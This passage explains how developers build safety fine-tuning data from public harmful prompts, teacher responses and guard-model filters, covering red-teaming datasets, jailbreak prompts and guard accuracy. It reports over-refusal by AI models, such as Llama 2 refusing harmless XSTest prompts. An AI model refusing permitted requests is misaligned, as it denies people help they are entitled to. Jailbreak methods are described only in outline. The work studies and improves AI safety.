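# Safety fine-tuning data from public harmful prompts and guard-filtered responses

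## What safety fine-tuning data is and how it is made

Safety fine-tuning data is a collection of requests and responses that developers use to teach a language model how to answer people who ask for something dangerous. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its first and longest phase of training, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and will often continue a request for help poisoning someone much as it would a request for a recipe. Developers then train the base model further on examples of good answers, including the safety data.

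To make safety fine-tuning data, many developers first collect harmful prompts, mostly from public datasets. A prompt is harmful if a full answer would help cause harm under a stated policy. A strong model, called the teacher model, writes responses to these prompts. A separate classifier, called the guard model, then labels each response as safe or unsafe, often with a harm category. The developers discard the unsafe responses and use the rest for supervised fine-tuning.

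### How supervised fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts, token by token. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. Training adjusts the weights to push down this number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

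At each position in the response, the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the response so far. The loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 0.02 gives about 3.9. The total includes only the response tokens, so the model is trained to write the answer but not the harmful request.

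Training averages the loss over many examples, and because refusals are short, their weight depends on how the average is taken. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes two methods. The first averages over all response tokens in a batch, so if a batch consists of a 50-token refusal and a 4,950-token maths solution, the refusal gets 1% of the weight. The second averages within each conversation and then across conversations, so the same refusal gets half the weight.

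A few thousand examples can be enough to change how a model answers dangerous requests, even after pretraining on trillions of tokens. The usual explanation is the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises: a model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mainly changes the style and format of its answers. A base model has already seen many refusals in its pretraining text, so it can finish a response that opens with "I cannot help with that", but it rarely opens that way itself. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly shifts the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that the rest of the response follows from what the base model already does.

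The loss favours this shortcut because training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus that token's probability. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and each later token 0.9, given the tokens before it, the push is proportional to 0.98 for the first token and 0.1 for each later one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for the idealised case in which later tokens are nearly certain. In the models measured in the paper, later tokens had probabilities nearer 0.5, so the push was less concentrated on early tokens than in the idealised case.

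A few thousand safety examples do not necessarily make a model safe. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from LLM360, a project that publishes its full training recipes. Its first chat version was trained on roughly 2,700 safety examples among more than four million others. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM360 K2* that this version was vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to make a model ignore its safety training. They then built a safety set many times larger.

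### The pipeline, with one example

A developer first needs a harm taxonomy, which is a list of the categories of harm the model should not help with, such as fraud, self-harm or weapons. Liu and colleagues extended a published taxonomy from six types and 60 categories to eight types and more than 120 categories, adding regional topics and cybersecurity.

One person might ask which cleaning products to mix to make a flatmate ill, while another asks which ones never to use together in a small bathroom. Full answers to the two questions would share most of their facts, but a taxonomy would put the first under violence or dangerous substances and the second in no category. The policy therefore has to consider what the person is asking for, because banning the facts would also block the safety advice.

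Prompts like the flatmate question can come from public datasets, paid annotators or other language models. Developers also add jailbreak versions, such as one in which a character in a story makes the same request. Collections overlap a good deal, so the K2 team converted every entry into a vector that represents its meaning and removed 19,391 duplicates, defined as entries whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9.

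The bathroom question is a contrastive benign prompt, meaning a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one in wording or form. K2's annotators wrote such prompts by hand, and their example is a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process. Without benign prompts, the training data would contain only refusals (responses that decline to do what the prompt asks), and the model would drift toward refusing everything, as Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) observed in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. Refusing an acceptable request is called over-refusal.

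Some benign prompts need more care than the bathroom question. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) separates prompts that a model can safely answer in full from prompts where a useful answer must still leave out some details. A novelist's request for a scene in which a character falls ill from cleaning fumes probably belongs in the second group. The model can describe the room, the symptoms and the ambulance, and leave out the quantities.

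The teacher model then writes responses, usually several per prompt, following a response policy that sets which kind of answer each prompt should get. NVIDIA lists as possible answers helpline information, a refusal with a brief explanation, and a reply to only the harmless part of a request. The K2 team gave its teacher a long safety instruction, plus a note on each prompt's type of risk and whether it was a direct attack, a jailbreak or a harmless lookalike. Developers can then leave the instruction out of the training examples, so that the new model learns to follow the policy without being shown it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for an open-weight model that the company introduced in November 2026.

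For models that think before answering, the teacher also writes a reasoning trace that comes before the final answer. The teacher can be the model being trained or a closely related model, in which case the data is called on-policy. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) produced two versions of its data using the same instruction, one written by the target model and one by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

For the two household questions, the teacher's candidates might look like this:

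| Question | Candidate response, in outline | Guard's label | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate | Declines, gives the reason in a sentence, offers help with the quarrel | Safe | Yes |
| Flatmate | Warns about the danger, then names the products and how to combine them | Unsafe | No |
| Flatmate | Declines, then lists the products anyway "so that you can avoid them" | Unsafe, if the guard catches it | It should go |
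| Bathroom | Names the products to keep apart, explains why, says what to do if someone feels ill | Safe | Yes |
| Bathroom | Declines to discuss chemicals | Safe | Yes, unless something else removes it |

A guard model typically receives the conversation and a taxonomy, and returns a verdict. With the instruction template in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), for example, the guard lists the harmful categories that the user's input or the response falls into, and developers can supply their own list. The guard isn't instructed to judge whether the response was useful. It therefore passes the refusal in the last row, which contains no harm, and a model trained on enough such rows learns to refuse harmless requests, such as questions about cleaning a bathroom.

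Some pipelines also check for needless refusal. Reflection AI uses a language model as a judge to discard responses that comply with harmful requests or refuse benign ones. The moderation model in *STAR-S* (2026) applies the same two tests. Both tests depend on knowing which prompts are harmful, so a mislabeled prompt can lead the filter to discard a correct response.

Guards also make mistakes about harm itself, which two rates describe. Harmful recall is the share of unsafe responses that the guard marks as unsafe, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe ones that it marks as unsafe. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and the guard has a harmful recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It removes 90 unsafe responses and 45 safe ones. The 865 that remain include 10 unsafe ones, a little over 1%. If a more careful teacher wrote only 10 unsafe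 responses in 1,000, the same guard would let through about one, so how clean the final data is depends on the teacher as much as on the filter. The 45 safe responses that the guard removes are also unlikely to be a random sample, because safe advice about toxic fumes looks more like a harmful answer than a pasta recipe does.

Developers then mix the examples that pass the filter into a larger body of general training data so that the model keeps its other skills. The proportion of safety data varies widely. The default mix in *Safety Mid-Training* has 10,000 records, half of them safety prompts from two public collections (WildJailbreak and PKU-SafeRLHF) and half general material such as chat and school maths problems. At Reflection AI, safety examples make up 1.6% of the SFT data for a separate safety model, whose behaviour the company then transfers to the released one. The two shares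 are hard to compare because a small share of a very large dataset can still contain many examples.

Finally, the developer tests the trained model on prompts it has not seen, because repeating the bathroom question would mostly test memory. A better test might ask about garden pesticides, once from someone who wants to harm a neighbour's dog and once from someone who wants to protect their own. Neuwinger and colleagues generate many variants of each original prompt, and they keep all the variants of a test prompt out of the training set to avoid testing memory.

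The main score on harmful prompts is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer. Qi and colleagues reserve the term for tests with an attack and call the score on plain requests the harmfulness rate, while Neuwinger and colleagues use ASR for both. ASR differs from the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse because, as Zbib and colleagues point out, a response that isn't a refusal may be a safe redirection or plain confusion. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so developers also report over-refusal, the share of benign test prompts that the model refuses.

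Developers often repeat the process after testing the model. Reflection AI built its data in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, found prompts that made the model misbehave or refuse needlessly, and added them to the training data for the next round.

### Why developers use public prompts and automatic filters

The most obvious reason to use public harmful prompts is that writing new ones is expensive. In addition to using public sources, the K2 team had six expert annotators write about 1,200 prompts, then guided 54 outsourced annotators in writing another 50,000 with help from language models. Few academic groups could pay for that. Working in other languages adds to the expense, and Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work as costly and slow. Language models are an imperfect substitute because well-aligned models often refuse to write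 or even translate harmful prompts.

The work is also unpleasant. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story in Dawn, opens with the people who must sort and annotate material before a system can learn to write an autopsy report. For safety data, annotators have to read, and sometimes invent, requests about abuse, suicide and violence, and then read the model's replies. A guard model can screen a hundred thousand responses without exposing anyone to them, although someone had to label the examples used to train it.

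A dataset's licence determines who may train on it and for what purpose. Liu and colleagues list a licence for each of the nine public datasets they used. Most allow commercial use, but the licence for ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 chat entries for testing moderation systems, does not. A company that copied the K2 recipe would have to drop ToxicChat or get permission to use it.

*WildTeaming at Scale*, the 2024 paper that introduced WildJailbreak, noted that developers of frontier models kept their safety training data closed even when they released the models' weights. Some have since become more open. NVIDIA, for example, names the public collections that supply its core safety prompts. But a research group that wants to train on safety data and let others check the work still has to start mainly from what other people have published.

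## 2022–2023: The first public harmful prompts and the first refusal data

Before 2022, researchers who wanted hostile prompts written by people had little beyond Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of about 5,000 conversations with small chatbots. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make its early models say something harmful, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic released the resulting 38,961 conversations in August 2022, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes them.

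The workers chose their own topics, and Anthropic gave them no definition of harm. Reviewers later labeled a random sample of 1,000 conversations using a list of 20 topics. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying, and bullying. About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, and a few saved time by reusing a template with different words. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Ganguli and colleagues offered the data for studying attacks and building harm classifiers, but warned users not to treat it as comprehensive. They estimated that the crowdworkers' pay alone cost at least $60,000, which probably helps explain why later projects reused these prompts.

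Anthropic also used red-team conversations for a second dataset, HH-RLHF, named for "helpful and harmless" and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a preference model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. At each turn, crowdworkers saw two replies and picked the more helpful one if they were asking for ordinary help, or the more harmful one if they were red teaming. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons in the base set. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harmlessness.

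Anthropic published each comparison as a pair of texts, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the harmlessness data, "chosen" means only that the other reply was worse, but a developer could easily mistake the chosen reply for a safe answer and fine-tune a model on it. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations. The model had declined or explained the harm in 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer, for example by repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful.

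Anthropic had warned that training a chatbot directly on HH-RLHF was "likely to lead to harmful models", but some developers did so anyway. MPT-7B-Chat, for example, was trained on a mix that included HH-RLHF. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2023) found that it often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand the question, a common reply in HH-RLHF. The prompts were therefore more useful than the replies, and in 2023 several groups kept the prompts and obtained new responses to them.

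### Three collections from 2023

The largest of these efforts, *BeaverTails* from Peking University (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), collected new answers to old red-team questions. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) built a test set from new questions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a third collection, AdvBench, and an automated way to find jailbreak prompts.

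| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Size | Harm categories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Anthropic's crowdworkers, plus one other source | 16,851 prompts with 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs | 14 | Training with RLHF, and training moderation models |
| Do-Not-Answer | GPT-4, with edits by the researchers | 939 questions | 12 types of harm in 5 risk areas | Testing |
| AdvBench | A language model without safety training, from examples by the researchers | 500 instructions and 500 harmful strings of text | No labels; themes include cybercrime, threats and misinformation | Testing attacks |

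The answers in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often complied with harmful requests. More than 70 crowdworkers labelled them. The dataset's reported total of 333,963 question-answer pairs counts each pair about three times, because three workers on average judged each one. Workers agreed on whether a pair was safe 82% of the time, and 55% of the labels were "unsafe". BeaverTails therefore needed filtering or new responses before it could be used as SFT data.

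Ji and colleagues judged each question and answer as a pair, so a pair counts as safe if the question is harmful but the answer steers the person away from harm. They also had the workers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged a model trained on these rankings more harmless than the original Alpaca in 83% of comparisons, against 66% for a model trained on HH-RLHF. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the gap does not measure the effect of the data alone.

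Three annotators read six models' answers to every question in Do-Not-Answer. Meta's Llama 2 gave 3 harmful answers, GPT-4 gave 23, and ChatGLM2, the worst of the six, gave 85, or 9%. The questions were therefore fairly easy even for 2023 models. Wang and colleagues had removed or rewritten questions with an innocent reading, such as how to scare someone, because they wanted only questions that a model should not simply answer. This made grading easier, but it also meant, as they acknowledged, that a model that refused everything would have ranked first.

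### Llama 2 and safety context distillation

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's safety training in some detail, but Meta did not release the prompts. Annotators wrote adversarial prompts, each combining a type of risk with a style of attack, and a safe response to each prompt. Wang and colleagues list the three types of risk as criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice, for example on medicine. A good response first addressed any immediate danger, then explained the risks, and then gave further information if possible. Meta added these demonstrations to its general SFT data. After a few thousand demonstrations, the model was writing detailed safe responses, and Meta moved on to RLHF to teach it more nuanced ones.

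Meta also had the model write safe responses itself, using a method called safety context distillation. The developer puts a safety instruction $s$, such as a sentence telling the model it is a responsible assistant, before a harmful prompt $x$. The model then samples a response $y$ from $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid s, x)$, where $\theta_0$ are the weights before this training. The developer drops $s$ and fine-tunes the model on $x$ and $y$ with the usual SFT loss, so the model learns to respond to $x$ alone as it used to respond to $s$ and $x$ together.

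Anthropic had already used context distillation in 2022 to save room in the model's input, with 14 sample conversations in place of the instruction. But Ganguli and colleagues found that red teamers had about as much success against a model prompted with those conversations as against a plain one. Distillation copies the effect of the prompt, so a prompt that does little to stop attacks will produce training data that also does little to stop them.

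Meta found that the method could also lower the quality of responses to harmless prompts and cause more needless refusals, so it applied the method only to adversarial prompts. Even then, Meta kept a new response only if a safety reward model (a preference model trained on safety comparisons) scored it above the original. This check resembled later guard filtering, except that it compared two responses, while a guard labels each one separately.

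### How much safety data a model needed

Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know how much safety data an open model needs, but found no public set of harmful prompts with proper refusals. To make one, they drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-team conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write a safe response to each. Most of the responses were refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo turn the questions into instructions, so a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. This process was close to the modern pipeline, which also uses public prompts and a teacher model but checks the responses with a guard model instead of human reviewers.

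The researchers took 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. They fine-tuned the base models LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mix. For comparison, they also trained models with no safety examples, and the LLaMA 7B version gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand.

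To compare the mixes, they trained a classifier on the red teamers' own ratings to score the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with only 100 safety examples and had fallen substantially with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the mix. Scores from OpenAI's moderation service followed the same trend, as did the results for the other two base models. The classifier rated even ordinary helpful answers as harmful because it had learned only from red-team conversations. A second version, also trained on harmless examples, confirmed the trend.

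Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data did little damage to general skills. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, without them and 77.1% with 2,000 of them.

Needless refusals did increase, however. The researchers asked the models 50 safe questions that resembled unsafe ones, such as where to shoot a photo. Models trained on more safety examples were overcautious more often. With 2,000 examples, LLaMA 7B was overcautious on more than half of the questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this sort, but they did not test this.

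Models trained on the original red-team questions complied with malicious instructions more often than models trained on the questions rewritten as instructions. Both sets of prompts asked for much the same things, so the models' refusals depended partly on how a request was phrased.

### XSTest and needless refusals

The 50 safe questions came from an early version of a test that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, designed to measure this fault. The full test has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Five types use an alarming word or phrase harmlessly:

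- words with two meanings, as in buying a can of coke
- figures of speech, such as killing time
- harmless targets, such as weeds
- harmless contexts, such as building a weapon in the video game Minecraft
- definitions, such as what LSD is

Two more types are questions about discrimination in which either the group or the accusation is absurd, such as why white grapes should not have children. The other three cover historical events, public information about well-known people and institutions, and private details of fictional characters.

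The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, which the researchers made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. "Kill a Python process", for instance, becomes "kill a person". These prompts expose a model that avoids needless refusals by answering everything. Two people labelled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In a partial refusal, the model usually refuses first and then answers anyway.

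An early preprint reported heavy over-refusal by Llama 2 when it ran with the safety instruction that Meta supplied. After this and other criticism, Meta stopped recommending the instruction. The revised paper tested the model with and without it:

| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partially refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with Meta's original instruction | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
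| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety instruction | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

When given Meta's instruction, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with harmless contexts, including ones about video games. GPT-4 had trouble mainly with prompts about fictional characters' private details, and fully refused about half of them.

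Röttger and colleagues attributed the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model reacts to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. If nearly every training prompt that contains "kill" comes with a refusal, a model can get a low loss by refusing whenever the word appears. Meta and Mistral had not published their training data, so the researchers could not check this explanation. Lexical overfitting also can't fully explain the refusals, because removing the instruction halved Llama 2's needless refusals, full and partial together, and adding one to Mistral 7B produced them without changing its weights.

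XSTest is a limited measure of everyday over-refusal because its prompts are single English questions, and some are unusual, such as a request for James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues also cautioned that a good score does not show that a model is well calibrated in general. Researchers have since built larger tests, including OR-Bench, which *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, cites alongside XSTest.

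By the end of 2023, the usual view was that a few hundred safety examples were enough to make a model refuse plain harmful requests, and that many more would make it refuse harmless ones. The evidence for the first claim came largely from three base models with at most 13 billion parameters, which newer models have long since replaced. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to jailbreak their models. They also kept the general data fixed at 20,000 examples, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the mix. A larger number can be a much smaller share, since 500 examples made up 2.4% of their data, while the 2,700 in the data for K2's first chat version made up less than 0.1%.

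The view that adding safety data leads to more needless refusals was also less general than it sounded, because the added examples were almost all refusals of harmful prompts. GPT-4 refused as many of XSTest's unsafe prompts as Llama 2 did without Meta's instruction, but made less than a third as many needless refusals, so the two kinds of refusal did not have to rise together. Both Bianchi and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues suggested that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data might help, and developers began to do so on a large scale in 2024.

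## 2023–2026: Guard models, how they decide and what they miss

Bianchi and colleagues could review 2,000 responses by hand, but later safety datasets held tens or hundreds of thousands. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, an open-weight language model that labels messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Meta built it to screen live conversations, but developers can also use its labels to choose responses for a training set. Developers have since also used guard models as a source of reward in reinforcement learning and as judges in safety tests.

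Companies already offered tools for moderating online posts, including OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that these tools suited chatbots poorly because they did not distinguish between a user asking for harmful content and a model providing it, each enforced one fixed policy, and developers could not retrain them.

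### How a guard reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is Meta's Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on labelled conversations. Its input has four parts: a numbered taxonomy that describes what each category forbids, the conversation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, and the format for the answer. The first token of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories.

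A developer can also use the probability of the first token as a score. With $\phi$ for the guard's weights, $g$ for the taxonomy and instructions, and $c$ for the conversation, the score is

$$s = p_\phi(\text{unsafe} \mid g, c)$$

The guard normally outputs the more probable label, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.5. A developer who wants a stricter filter can discard every response that scores above, say, 0.2. This catches more unsafe responses but also discards more safe ones.

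Inan and colleagues built their training data from Anthropic's red-team conversations. They kept only the first message of each and had an internal Llama model write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team labelled every prompt and response. This produced 13,997 pairs, three quarters of which were used for training. Coverage was uneven, with 4,292 responses under criminal planning and only 96 under suicide and self-harm.

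The researchers also wanted the guard to follow whatever taxonomy it received, so that developers could supply their own. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the taxonomy and changed the label to "safe". A response that explains how to make an illegal drug is then labelled unsafe only if the taxonomy mentions drugs. They also shuffled the category numbers to stop the guard from memorising them.

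### WildGuard and Aegis 2.0

Llama Guard did much worse on jailbreak prompts than on direct ones. Han, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, measured this with the F1 score, which combines harmful recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On responses to direct prompts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 67%. On responses to jailbreak prompts it had 26%.

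Han and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a guard called WildGuard to classify whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Its training and test data, WildGuardMix, has about 92,000 labelled examples. The training set has 48,783 prompts without responses and 37,976 prompt–response pairs. Most of the prompts are synthetic, and the rest come from real chatbot logs and older collections, including HH-RLHF and Anthropic's red-team data.

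The researchers sent each synthetic prompt to a set of models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. Models do not always obey, so GPT-4 labelled the responses from open models, and the researchers re-sorted those whose labels did not match the instruction. They also trained a prototype classifier and examined its mistakes in identifying refusals. Most involved responses that complied but added warnings or caveats, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more of these.

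Training on all three tasks together raised WildGuard's average F1 on four public tests of response harm to 82%, from 76% for a model trained only to detect harmful responses. Leaving out the prompts from older, human-written collections lowered F1 by as much.

Han and colleagues also put WildGuard in front of a chatbot with little resistance to jailbreaks, which lowered the chatbot's attack success rate from 79.8% to 2.4%. This result is a poor guide to how well the guard would clean a training set, because there it could block an exchange based on the prompt alone. Safety datasets are full of harmful prompts by design, so only the guard's verdict on the response is useful for filtering them.

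GPT-4 generated about 85% of WildGuard's training data, and OpenAI restricts commercial use of its models' output. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built for companies to use, also known as Nemotron Content Safety v2. Its prompts come from HH-RLHF, Do-Not-Answer and two collections of adversarial prompts. Mistral-7B, an open model that complied with many harmful requests, wrote the responses. Twelve annotators then applied a taxonomy of 12 core categories and 9 finer ones. They could mark ambiguous cases "needs caution" and describe in their own words any harm the taxonomy lacked. Several of the finer categories came from these descriptions.

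The annotators labelled whole conversations, so a conversation with a harmful question counted as unsafe even if the response was a proper refusal. For conversations labelled unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether the response alone was safe. Without this vote, F1 on WildGuard's test responses was more than 20 points lower, at 51%.

Mistral-7B had refused so rarely that the dataset contained few good refusals. The team added 5,200 safe responses from Google's Gemma-2-27B, which they prompted to vary its approach. Some responses refuse directly, while others explain the consequences, offer a different kind of help or turn to a safer topic. Adding them raised average F1 across four outside tests by only half a point and slightly lowered F1 on NVIDIA's own test. Their main benefit appeared later, in an audit of guard training data.

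### Graded labels, reasoning and current scores

Whether a borderline message is safe depends on whose policy applies. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a third label, "controversial", for such cases. Developers can count controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The Qwen team had few examples labelled "controversial", so they used models to find more. They split 1.19 million training examples into two halves and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled an example controversial if the strict and loose models disagreed.

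The difference between the modes is large for prompts. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version scores 91% in strict mode and 76% in loose mode on prompts from the first Aegis dataset, but 69% in strict mode and 81% in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test. A guard with only two labels can't match both tests' policies. For responses, which matter more for filtering, the modes were usually within two points of each other. The report's headline averages use whichever mode did better on each test, so they somewhat overstate how well the guard would work for a developer with unlabelled data, who would have to pick a mode in advance.

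Other teams trained guards to reason before giving a verdict. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain the labels in WildGuardMix, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write such explanations before its answer. Average F1 on standard safety tests rose from 83.2% to 84.1%. When the guard classified only responses, F1 rose by half a point, about as much as it varied between runs. The gain was larger when the guard had to apply an unfamiliar policy, with F1 rising from 84.5% to 87.8%.

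A model trained on 5,000 explanations did as well on the safety tests as one trained on the full set, and one-sentence explanations worked nearly as well as those averaging 15 sentences. Running the model with full reasoning took 2.7 times as long as without it, which is a drawback in a live chatbot but hardly matters when filtering a dataset. At the speeds Sreedhar and colleagues measured on eight GPUs, 100,000 responses would take about half an hour without reasoning and an hour and a half with it.

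NVIDIA's guard from August 2026, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, has 4 billion parameters and judges images as well as text in 12 languages. Its reasoning is optional and again had mixed effects. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, reasoning raised F1 from 72% to 83% under a game company's policy but lowered it from 86% to 73% under a film company's.

Supplying a policy in the input may also be safer than retraining the guard for a new field. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that fine-tuning on harmless instructions degraded all three guards they tried, although their test was small, with 20 harmful prompts and keyword scoring.

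The table gives F1 scores for detecting harmful responses on three tests. For the XSTest column, Han and colleagues collected models' responses to XSTest prompts and had people label the responses.

| Guard | WildGuard's test | XSTest responses | Aegis 2.0 test | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 51% | 82% | – | Han and colleagues |
| WildGuard (2024) | 75% | 95% | 83% | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
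| Guard trained on Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 76% | 88% | 87% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 67% | 88% | 64% | *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* |
| Qwen3Guard (2025) | 79% | 92% | 86% | *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026) | 77% | 87% | 85% | *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* |

Guards tend to do best on data that resembles their training set, which gives WildGuard an advantage in the first two columns and NVIDIA's guards one in the third. Scores on WildGuard's test have risen by only about four points since 2024, although language models have improved greatly in that time. Nemotron 3.5's main advance was in breadth, and Qwen3Guard still beats it on all three text tests.

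### What the filter lets through

F1 doesn't tell a developer how many unsafe responses will end up in the training data. For that, they need the guard's harmful recall $r$, its false-positive rate $f$, and the share $u$ of the teacher's responses that are unsafe. The unsafe share after filtering is

$$u' = \frac{u(1-r)}{u(1-r) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, measured a harmful recall of 67.4% for WildGuard on its own test set. If a teacher wrote 10,000 responses, 1,000 of them unsafe, and the false-positive rate were 3%, WildGuard would remove 674 unsafe responses and 270 safe ones. Of the 9,056 left, 326 would be unsafe.

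How much a second guard helps depends on whether it makes the same errors as the first. A second guard with the same two rates would catch 67.4% of the 326 unsafe responses that got through if its errors were independent of the first guard's, but none of them if its errors were identical.

| Filter | Unsafe responses left | Safe responses left | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
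| One guard | 326 | 8,730 | 3.6% |
| Two guards with independent errors | 106 | 8,468 | 1.2% |
| Two guards with identical errors | 326 | 8,730 | 3.6% |

Real pairs of guards probably fall between the last two rows. Llama Guard, WildGuard and the guards trained on Aegis 2.0 all learned partly from prompts that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. Ghosh and colleagues also chose the three models for their vote by how well the votes matched WildGuard's labels. If the second guard caught 30% of what the first one missed, the unsafe share would be about 2.6%. A developer can estimate the overlap by running both guards on a few hundred human-labelled responses, which is more informative than comparing the guards' separate scores.

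The assumed false-positive rate of 3% is reasonable for WildGuard. On its test set of 282 harmful and 1,406 harmless responses, a recall of 67.4% means that it caught 190 of the harmful ones. The F1 of 75.9% that Feng and colleagues report then implies about 29 false alarms, or 2% of the harmless responses. The same calculation for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode gives 229 caught and about 69 false alarms, or 5%. So Qwen3Guard catches 39 more harmful responses and wrongly flags about 40 more harmless ones. In the example with 10,000 responses, it would let through 188 unsafe responses instead of 326 and remove about 440 safe ones.

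This is often a good tradeoff for a training set, because a developer can generate more responses to replace those lost. But if most of the lost responses are safe advice on sensitive subjects, refusals will make up a larger share of the remaining data.

Recall also varies with the data. Feng and colleagues measured WildGuard's recall at 79.3% on BeaverTails and 84.8% on Aegis 2.0. At 84.8%, only 152 of every 1,000 unsafe responses would get through. WildGuard's own test is harder, partly because many of its prompts are jailbreaks. These figures may not apply to a current teacher model. The responses in WildGuard's test, for example, came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. A stronger teacher produces fewer unsafe responses, but they may be subtler and harder for a guard to detect.

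### Errors in the labels

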